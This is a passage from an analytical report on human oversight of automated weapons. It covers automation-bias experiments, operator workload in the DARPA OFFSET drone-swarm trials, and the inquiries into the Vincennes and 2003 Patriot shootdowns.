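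These participants had no advice from a machine and were a few metres from someone apparently about to hurt them. A weapon operator is often safer and further away. The participants' situation is most like that of an operator in the loop who has approved one valid target after another. If only 1% of a machine's nominations are wrong, that operator will usually approve dozens of valid targets before meeting a wrong one, which is much more likely to form a habit than 21 scenarios in 32. An operator on the loop instead gets used to leaving the controls alone, so learning to suppress a trigger pull may do little for someone who has to remember to press "stop".

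### Does a deadline increase reliance on the machine?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. In the policy paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude only that time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias either worse or better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which time pressure increased dependence on automation, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which time pressure reduced it.

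Rice and colleagues had people search aerial photographs for military vehicles with the help of an automated aid. A person who runs out of time may not have looked at the part of the photograph that contains the vehicle, and then has little choice but to accept the aid's answer. If the aid is better than the person, this improves the result, because the person has fewer chances to overrule it wrongly.

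Rieger and Manzey's participants screened X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. Some saw the aid's advice before inspecting the bag and others saw it afterward. When the advice came first, a shorter time limit harmed performance about as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterward, it protected performance against the shorter limit. Time pressure didn't improve performance in either case, though it would have if hurried people had simply deferred to a better machine.

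The difference in deadlines may explain the conflicting results. With a very short deadline, people have no time to form an opinion, so they can only go by the machine's answer. With a slightly longer one, they have time to form a poor opinion, which they may then defend. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies the deadline from one extreme to the other while keeping the task the same.

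Researchers also define reliance in different ways. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured it by how often people asked software for help. Their 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned missiles to missions by hand or asked the software for a plan, which met the basic constraints but was usually not the best available. They normally had five minutes. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan.

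Time pressure doubled the odds of calling for the software more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but overall scores did not change significantly. But several participants said afterward that they should have used the software when the orders changed and had been under too much pressure to think of it. Because the new orders brought surprise and extra work as well as a deadline, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. Participants also had to request the software's help, whereas an air-defence operator gets the computer's label automatically.

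Rosbach and colleagues measured how far advice moved people's judgements by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI's figure, but it did not make the errors more frequent.

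A standard measure of this kind of influence is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Across many kinds of task, people move about 30% of the way toward advice on average. In their final estimates, the pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more weight under time pressure.

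A decision to fire has only two outcomes, so the same increase in the weight an operator gives the computer's estimate may or may not change the decision. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 70% chance that a target is civilian, the computer puts it at 10%, and the operator vetoes any attack when the chance is above 50%. If the operator gives the computer's estimate a weight of 0.3, the operator's own estimate falls to 52% and the veto stands. With a weight of 0.4, it falls to 46% and the attack goes ahead. If the operator had started at 95%, the veto would have stood with either weight. An experiment can therefore find that haste makes people give the computer's estimate more weight without finding more wrong decisions, especially if few of its cases are close calls.

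In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers more often, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from an algorithm and 4.1 points after advice from a human. Difficulty therefore made them more open to advice in general, with no sign of a greater effect for advice from algorithms. Those rounds differed in both time limit and visibility, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the time limit.

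Of these experiments, Holbrook's had the highest rate of giving in to machine advice, even though it had no deadline. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of deference. Having no independent way to check the machine's answer may matter more. An operator with a forty-second veto window often has both problems, and doubling the window would do little about the second unless the operator used the extra time to make a phone call or look through another sensor.

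### From students to trained crews

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment three years later with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the comparison group.

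Kahn and colleagues give this as 3.9% of trials against 9.0%, which makes both groups look more resistant than they were. The number of trials matches the number of easier rounds with any advice from the algorithm, and about half of that advice was right. A participant could also be talked out of a right answer only after giving one. Allowing for both gives rates that are easier to compare with other experiments:

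| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, of rounds where the advice was wrong (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Followed wrong advice after a right first answer (estimate) | about 35% | 10–16% |

The last row uses practice scores to estimate how many first answers were right. The range for cadets allows for the possibility that they may have done worse under time limits. Both groups gave in less often than Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to check.

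The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, which would make anyone harder to mislead, but the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence against the theory that experience with AI protects people, although the analysis tested only for a linear relationship and could have missed one that rises and then falls.

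Military training may explain the difference. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches all of them about AI. But they also chose a military career, won admission to a selective academy and volunteered for the survey. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% took part. They took the survey in 2025, after chatbots had spread, while the public sample dates from 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does not bias the comparison because the aircraft task had not changed, but participants' ideas about AI may have changed.

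The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. This behaviour is sensible when such descriptions are accurate, but here the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials. This is weak evidence about distrust of algorithms because, if half of the advice was correct, people "rejected" about 90% of it. That is possible only if the count includes many people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

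Studies of working professionals suggest that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the pathologists abandoned right answers at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that researchers have found in other medical specialties. Air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation, but Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that the controllers' performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect.

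The content of the training matters as well as the amount. In *A Reasonable Officer*, the odds of shooting the man who was threatening only himself rose by 37% with each additional level of police training and by 12% with each additional year of service. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets who learned where to direct their gaze made better decisions about whether to fire, while those who had conventional firearms training improved at hitting a static target quickly. One of Boussemart's participants, an experienced Air Force officer, had learned from his work to trust planning software and accepted its answers as good enough. That habit worked well with software that always obeyed the constraints, but it would have been dangerous with an aid that sometimes chose the wrong target.

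Asking military people about AI is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way. The West Point cadets were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, yet some still gave up the right answer when the AI disagreed.

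Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces are well placed to limit automation bias because they can test equipment, train its users and dictate procedures. The cadets' results are consistent with that, but answering a twelve-minute survey for course credit is very different from working in a crew at the end of a night shift. Crews know their equipment, can talk to each other and may have a procedure for doubtful targets, which should make them better than a student alone at a screen. But their superiors may punish a missed missile more severely than a wrong shot, and they may have watched the machine be right for months. No participant in the experiments with scripted advice had that experience with a machine, and it could easily affect a crew's decisions more than classroom training does.

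## Experiments and field trials with one operator and many units

An operator supervising several weapons has to choose which one to look at before judging any target. Meanwhile, the others keep flying, and one may be about to make a mistake. Researchers have measured how people cope with this, first in simulators and later with real robots.

Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. These ranges are too wide to help much in deciding how many drones to give an operator. The right number depends on what the operator has to do for each drone.

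### Missiles and drones in simulators

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but the operator redirected them when an urgent new target appeared and also had secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with air traffic control, where performance drops similarly as the number of aircraft rises from 10 or 11 to 17. Their results also support the 70% limit on how busy an operator should be.

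The limit on this task was between 12 and 16 missiles per operator. But the task was to match missiles to targets, and an operator could do it well without considering whether a target was genuine.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, used fewer vehicles and varied how much the software did. Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They controlled the drones by hand at some times, and at others were in the loop or on the loop, which researchers in this field call "management by consent" and "management by exception". The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and nobody told them which.

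Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This is encouraging for those who want people to approve attacks, although the sample of twelve participants and the fleet of four drones were both small. Cummings and Mitchell warn that too little automation can overload an operator's memory when time is short, while too much can leave the operator out of practice and unaware of what the vehicles are doing. Asking for consent may have kept operators informed without overwhelming them, but with forty drones the number of requests could easily become overwhelming.

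Under management by exception, vehicles no longer have to wait in a queue for permission, but they still have to wait for operators to notice that they need attention. In the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, this waiting cut predicted capacity by 36%. An operator on the loop may be just as slow to notice an attack that needs stopping.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

If the vehicles are good enough, the operator may have too little work. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports on four-hour sessions in which a simulated team of vehicles needed human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly. Hart's thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, which Cummings supervised, describes a similar set-up in which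 the vehicles had to search for, track and destroy targets.

Participants were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. They generally reacted faster to system-generated events over time, perhaps because they were learning the task. The best performer paid attention most of the time. The second best, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept returning to the screen at intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

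The experiment that MIT News covered shows that someone can do this job well with part of their attention, provided that they look back often enough. It is weak evidence for the article's claim that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experimenters assigned people different amounts of work but let them distract themselves, so good operators may have been able to get distracted without performing worse.

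How often an operator needs to check the screen depends on the length of the veto window. Suppose the operator of the airfield battery watches the screen for five minutes, looks away for five, and has no alarm. About 43% of forty-second veto windows would open and close while the operator was looking away. An operator who alternated every thirty seconds would look away for the same share of the shift but would see at least ten seconds of every window. A vehicle that needs a new route can usually wait until its operator looks back, so looking away does less harm in this kind of simulation than in air defence.

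### A hundred robots in a mock town

The largest field test of one person supervising many robots came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OFFSET considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising complex systems. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell where the US Army trains.

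Their team used small commercial drones and wheeled robots costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. A "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots and gave orders over a three-dimensional model of the town. Most orders were "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could pick the robots or let the software pick suitable ones nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, which the commander could start one phase at a time. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments, and says no one could drive that many vehicles individually.

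No single person had 100 real robots running at the same time in any of the measured shifts, although Adams's university, Oregon State, announced the result under the headline *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. On 16 November, a single commander had 91 real robots available, and 74 of them set off during the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different robots. The next day, one commander had more than 100 robots working at once, but they were all simulated. The largest real fleet, 140 robots, had two commanders.

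Simulated robots have some value as a test, since the commanders see and command them as they do real ones. But simulated robots never crowd together over the launch area or crash, and those were the events that gave the commanders trouble.

The measurements come from two commanders over twelve shifts, four of them held indoors with only simulated robots because of rain. Both commanders had joined the project in 2017 and helped to develop the system, and they normally used the interface for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with a few days' training would be very unlikely to do as well.

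The commanders also had help, so planning for one person per hundred robots based on these trials would leave out most of the crew. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and looked after the computers, and a colleague sometimes told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its human work into five roles. Its commander followed events on the software but did not directly command the swarm. An operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots.

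### Was the commander overloaded 3% of the time, or frequently?

The commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time, as IEEE Spectrum reported, but they crossed the overload threshold frequently, as Adams and her co-authors write.

To estimate workload, the team used a chest strap to record heart rate, breathing and posture, and other instruments to pick up speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these readings into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. A fifth score, for visual workload, came from an existing model because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. Every five seconds, the software combined the scores into an overall figure between 0 and 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

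Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues report 3.19%, which is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.) The overload was spread over eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the crossings into overload were frequent but lasted just a few minutes at a time.

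A few minutes, though short in a three-hour search, is a long time in air defence. The longest spell of overload was long enough for six of the airfield operator's veto windows in a row. Overload also came in bursts. On 16 November, 16% of estimates were in overload while a large group of distinguished visitors watched the shift, compared with 5% after they left.

The 3% is also a rough figure. The networks had been trained on a laboratory task in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, so the team filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress raises the heart rate, which made the commanders' physical workload look higher than it was. The team expected visual work to be a main part of the load, but an average value from a model would miss any moment when the commander had too much to look at. These last two errors have opposite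 effects, and nobody knows which was larger.

The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the sensor estimates. The experimenter asked for a rating about every ten minutes, which could easily miss an overload lasting two minutes. On the windy shift of 17 November, only one scheduled rating coincided with a high sensor estimate, and it was not recorded because of a distraction.

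### What pushed the commanders over the threshold

If the number of robots caused the overload, the largest swarms should have produced the most. They did not:

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30, indoors | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 16th, with visitors | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
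| 17th, 12:00, high wind and network faults | Varied, up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

(The percentages are calculated from Adams and colleagues' counts for each shift.) The highest share came from one of the smallest swarms, in a hotel conference room. The team had no speech recordings that day and used values from a model instead, so the exact figure may not be reliable. Even so, the size of the swarm alone would have given a planner little idea of when its commander would struggle.

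Adams and colleagues describe the commander's actions in several of the other cases. Launching many robots at once usually causes traffic jams, and the commander normally waits for the robots to clear them on their own. With visitors watching, the commander wanted to get the swarm moving and began giving orders by hand. The highest score of the exercise, 70, came a few minutes into that shift. The commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck, and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been disabled by a simulated enemy.

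The longest overload came the next day, when the team was using only 30 robots, all simulated. The communications network had been failing for most of an hour, and the commander was creating orders that the system did not carry out. Later in the shift, the display stopped showing where the robots were. Older drones began to fall in the wind while colleagues pressed the commander to bring the rest back.

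Both commanders said that selecting individual robots was hard work. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose, because it sometimes mixed real and simulated drones. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people standing near it. The same commander remembered giving orders while the display was at least half a minute out of date, and called this "flying blind". A delay that long would use up most of a forty-second veto window before an operator saw anything.

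These failures occurred in the systems supporting the swarm. Fan-out is calculated as if the operator time each robot needs depends only on that robot and its task. At Fort Campbell, robots often needed attention because a single fault had affected many of them at once. Such faults are likely to be common in war, since an enemy will try to jam the network.

### Directing a swarm is different from checking its targets

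The OFFSET trial measured the work of directing a swarm, which consisted of sending groups of robots to places, noticing when they got stuck and sending more. It did not measure how well a commander can check each target before the swarm uses force.

The targets were printed patterns, similar to QR codes, that stood for enemies, civilians, explosives and other things of interest. A robot's camera read the pattern, and the software looked up its meaning in a table. The organisers had decided in advance what each code meant, so the label was right whenever the camera read the code properly. Robots could then "neutralise" an enemy over a Bluetooth connection. The interface filtered what the robots had found and showed the commander the most relevant items. Nobody tested whether a commander would notice an enemy code on an object that was clearly something else, such as a bus.

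DARPA had good reason to use the codes, because they let the teams concentrate on running a large swarm instead of on recognising objects. But Adams and colleagues write that a system working from ordinary images might make more false identifications, or have to display confidence levels, and that either could add to the commander's workload. They expect that even a few live video feeds would increase that workload. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. Inside buildings, the robots were out of communication and could not send live pictures at all.

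Checking targets can take much more time than giving orders to groups of drones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander has 60 drones in six groups. Each group needs a new order every ten minutes, and each order takes 30 seconds to give, so the commander is busy for three minutes in every ten. If each drone also nominates one target every ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to check it, the checks add up to 20 minutes of work every ten minutes. Two people could do this if they never paused, but it would take three to keep each of them below the 70% limit.

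An army could truthfully say that one person commands all 60 drones whether or not it employed the three checkers. Without them, nobody would check individual targets, and there would be three fewer people able to refuse an unlawful attack.

Poor communications weaken supervision further. *GURU* also describes CODE, a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. When the link is down, the commander can still be said to direct aircraft that are carrying out earlier orders, but can't check what they find or stop them until it comes back.

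The closest field experience of checking comes from a different DARPA competition, in which robots searched underground for objects and the rules allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement and designed a rigid process for passing the robots' reports to the organisers. At the first event, held in a tunnel, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The team concluded that a person sometimes needed to step in quickly.

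This is evidence that a supervisor of several robots can catch labelling errors outside a laboratory. The supervisor's workload also rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the tools. But the robots carried no weapons, and the objects in the tunnel didn't move, so the supervisor could take a second look. To find out how well people check a swarm's targets, an experimenter would have to mix wrong target nominations with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operator stopped as the number of drones rose. Psychologists already run this kind of test with one target at a time.

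### Ways to give one operator more units

One person could run the swarm at Fort Campbell mainly because a single command could direct a group of robots. When the software could choose the robots, an order to survey a building took one decision whether it needed three drones or ten. One commander said that when they had to choose the robots themselves, they were "stuck in the mud" and could not think about anything else. Grouping saves less work for someone who checks targets. Ten drones sent on a single order may find thirty possible enemies, and the operator must then make thirty judgements or approve them as a batch.

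Another method is *adaptive automation*, in which software takes over part of the work when the operator is under strain and hands it back afterwards. De Visser and colleagues tested it in a simulated reconnaissance mission with several air and ground vehicles. Participants had to identify targets in drone images, plan routes, answer messages and notice changes on a display. The results favoured adaptive automation. Adams and colleagues also report an earlier laboratory experiment in which a system improved overall performance by using their workload estimates to decide how much to help the operator.

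For a weapon, it matters a great deal which task the software takes over, and a drop in the operator's workload doesn't show which task that was. Workload may fall because the software plans the routes, which leaves the operator more time for targets. It may also fall because the software identifies the targets, which removes a human judgement in the middle of an attack, when the operator is busiest.

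Alerts save operators from searching the screen for problems. The OFFSET interface made a sound when a robot found a hazard or was disabled by the enemy, and a synthetic voice announced when a tactic had failed. These alerts should help operators notice sooner when a robot needs attention, but not when the software has mislabelled a target.

Alerts also interrupt the operator. If each of 60 drones raised one every ten minutes, the operator would hear one every ten seconds on average. The OFFSET commanders found even conversation with colleagues disruptive, because they had to work out what the other person wanted and then find their place in the virtual town again. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, raise a similar concern about software that keeps producing new plans. The software is brittle enough to need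 a person's help, but giving that help can cause a high workload, so they tested three rates of replanning.

The remaining option is to add people. When the two OFFSET commanders shared the largest swarm, they split the town between them. The one who wore the sensors never reached overload and said that sharing made the work lighter. The other, whose workload nobody measured, found the work heavier because it now included warning a partner about orders that might conflict and working out which of them had caused something near the boundary. They were sharing the job for the first time, using software designed for one commander, so practice might have settled the disagreement.

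*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines swarms that change in size, drawing on older research into how recent workload affects a person's performance. An air-defence crew can go from an empty screen to thirty tracks within minutes, and a crew that copes with thirty after a steady build-up might not cope with that many after a quiet night. The OFFSET trial provides little evidence on this question because none of the estimates of its commanders' workload was low enough to count as underload.

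## What accident investigations found in air defence

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, and a few times they have shot down an airliner or an aircraft from their own side. The official inquiries into these incidents dealt with trained crews, live missiles and a real fear of attack, which simulators can't reproduce. In the best-documented case, investigators could also compare the crew's memories with the computer records.

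Much of the evidence concerns IFF ("identification friend or foe"), the radio query mentioned earlier. A transponder on the aircraft answers the query with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, but both military and civil aircraft can reply in Mode III, so a Mode III reply rules out very little. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but its transponder may also be broken, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty.

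### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all roughly 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. Aegis can launch missiles automatically, but Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself that morning, so a person was in the loop.

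Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry that produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team's analysts used the ship's data tapes to recover the airliner's height, speed and IFF replies second by second, along with many of the crew's button presses.

Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. *Vincennes* detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away, and the crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep another pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew run the ship's sensors and weapons.

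About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification reported a Mode II code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. The sailor had selected the aircraft on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the IFF equipment kept querying the area around the airport while the aircraft flew away. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry a signal unusually far.

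The air-warfare team now believed the aircraft was a fighter. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew radioed repeated warnings. Those on the civilian distress frequency addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. Fogarty thought that a pilot hearing them might not have known which aircraft the ship meant, and that this pilot was probably not listening, since he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

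Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions matching a fighter's. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began telling everyone on an internal voice circuit that it was descending. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed the whole time and was at 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first false report, Rogers decided to fire.

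The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed the reports on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators.

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain how several people could misread or misreport an altitude shown on a working display. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had called out the shrinking range and others took it for altitude, or that he had mixed up the two figures himself. The crew's recollections did not help decide between these explanations. Several members remembered an altitude of around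 7,800 feet before or at the moment of firing, but the tapes show the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Fogarty calculated that Captain Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, counting from the moment he learned of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and reviewed Fogarty's report, put the real figure at less than a minute, because Rogers was occupied with the gunboats until the aircraft was about ten miles away. By Crist's estimate, supervising two fights at once took away almost three minutes of Rogers's time to decide.

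Aegis had an accurate track of the aircraft, which was climbing and sending a Mode III code. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system could do when they write, in their policy paper on automation bias, that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Fogarty concluded that if the captain had relied on the Aegis data alone, he might not have fired, which is an argument for trusting machines more.

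The equipment also made the mistakes easier to make. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft, and consider showing altitude on the large screens. The tapes also show that the system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. A minute or two before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away in a different direction. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks on the data link, and nothing in his report suggests that this misled anyone, but an operator used to the old number could easily have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude.

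The ship's organisation weakened the checks on what Rogers heard. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, in the post that should have screened the reports. The officer beside him also had to relay the air and surface picture to the admiral by radio. Rogers ran the ship by "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the commander objects. He was therefore on the loop for his crew's actions, while also being in the loop for the missile.

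Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist censured the air-warfare adviser by letter, but Crowe objected and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crist also thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have determined Rogers' decision. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. He had some reason to prefer that conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, both of which Fogarty's report contradicted.

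### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's land-based counterpart to Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one.

The first of the two aircraft was a British Tornado. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) recounts that a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the classification, but they accepted it and fired, killing both airmen. Coco names poor training as one reason. The British Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry and also thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The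 second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong motive to fire. The Tornado's apparent failure to answer IFF would have seemed to confirm the computer's label. Like the participants in the drone-strike experiment, the ground crew may have had nothing to check that label against, unless they could reach a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were returning.

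In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Kahn and colleagues report that the board described a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews would have very little time to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile.

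That reasoning is sound for a battery facing a barrage of missiles, but a classifier's mistakes matter more when most of what it tracks is friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery tracks ten enemy missiles and 4,000 friendly aircraft over a campaign. Its classifier identifies every missile but mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. The crew gets 14 warnings, four of them about friendly aircraft. With only 100 friendly aircraft, the same classifier would mislabel one about once in ten campaigns. A crew could reasonably trust its warnings in that second campaign, but trusting them as much in the first would kill people.

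Critics also faulted the training, which emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged that trust. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew "de facto a fully automated system".

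John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the battery without thinking hard enough about what this left for the crew to do. Supervising a battery well takes expertise, which people acquire through long and varied practice. Drills produce crews who can carry out the steps quickly but don't know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Bainbridge predicted something similar for industrial plants in 1983, though plant operators rarely have to make their hardest decisions within a minute.

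### Similar machines, different habits

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show how an organisation can affect its operators' reliance on automation. The two systems offer almost the same choices:

- A person can judge each radar track and label it.
- The computer can label the tracks.
- The computer can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person.
- The computer can fire on anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

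The Army's doctrine favoured the last of these, and its training rewarded speed. The Navy preferred to have people decide. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells the crew to have as many aircraft as possible look at an unidentified contact.

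The mistakes fit these habits. Patriot crews accepted an incorrect label, while the *Vincennes* crew trusted one another's reports over a correct number on the display. But doctrine may not explain all of the difference. The comparison rests on one ship and a few batteries. The manual also dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned, and a cruiser has far more people available than a battery in a desert.

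People who distrust a machine may still fire. Under the same manual, sailors who are short of time and cannot get the correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot operator who trusts a "hostile" label and a sailor who distrusts the absence of one may therefore both shoot. The outcome then depends on what the crew does by default when it is unsure, and whether it has time to do anything else.

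A larger crew protects better against error only if its members check the evidence separately. On *Vincennes*, three other people supported the coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. Most of the team shared voice circuits, which were so crowded that people struggled to get messages through. A false report could reach most of the team within seconds, and a person who heard it from two colleagues might take it as confirmed.

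### Tehran, 2020

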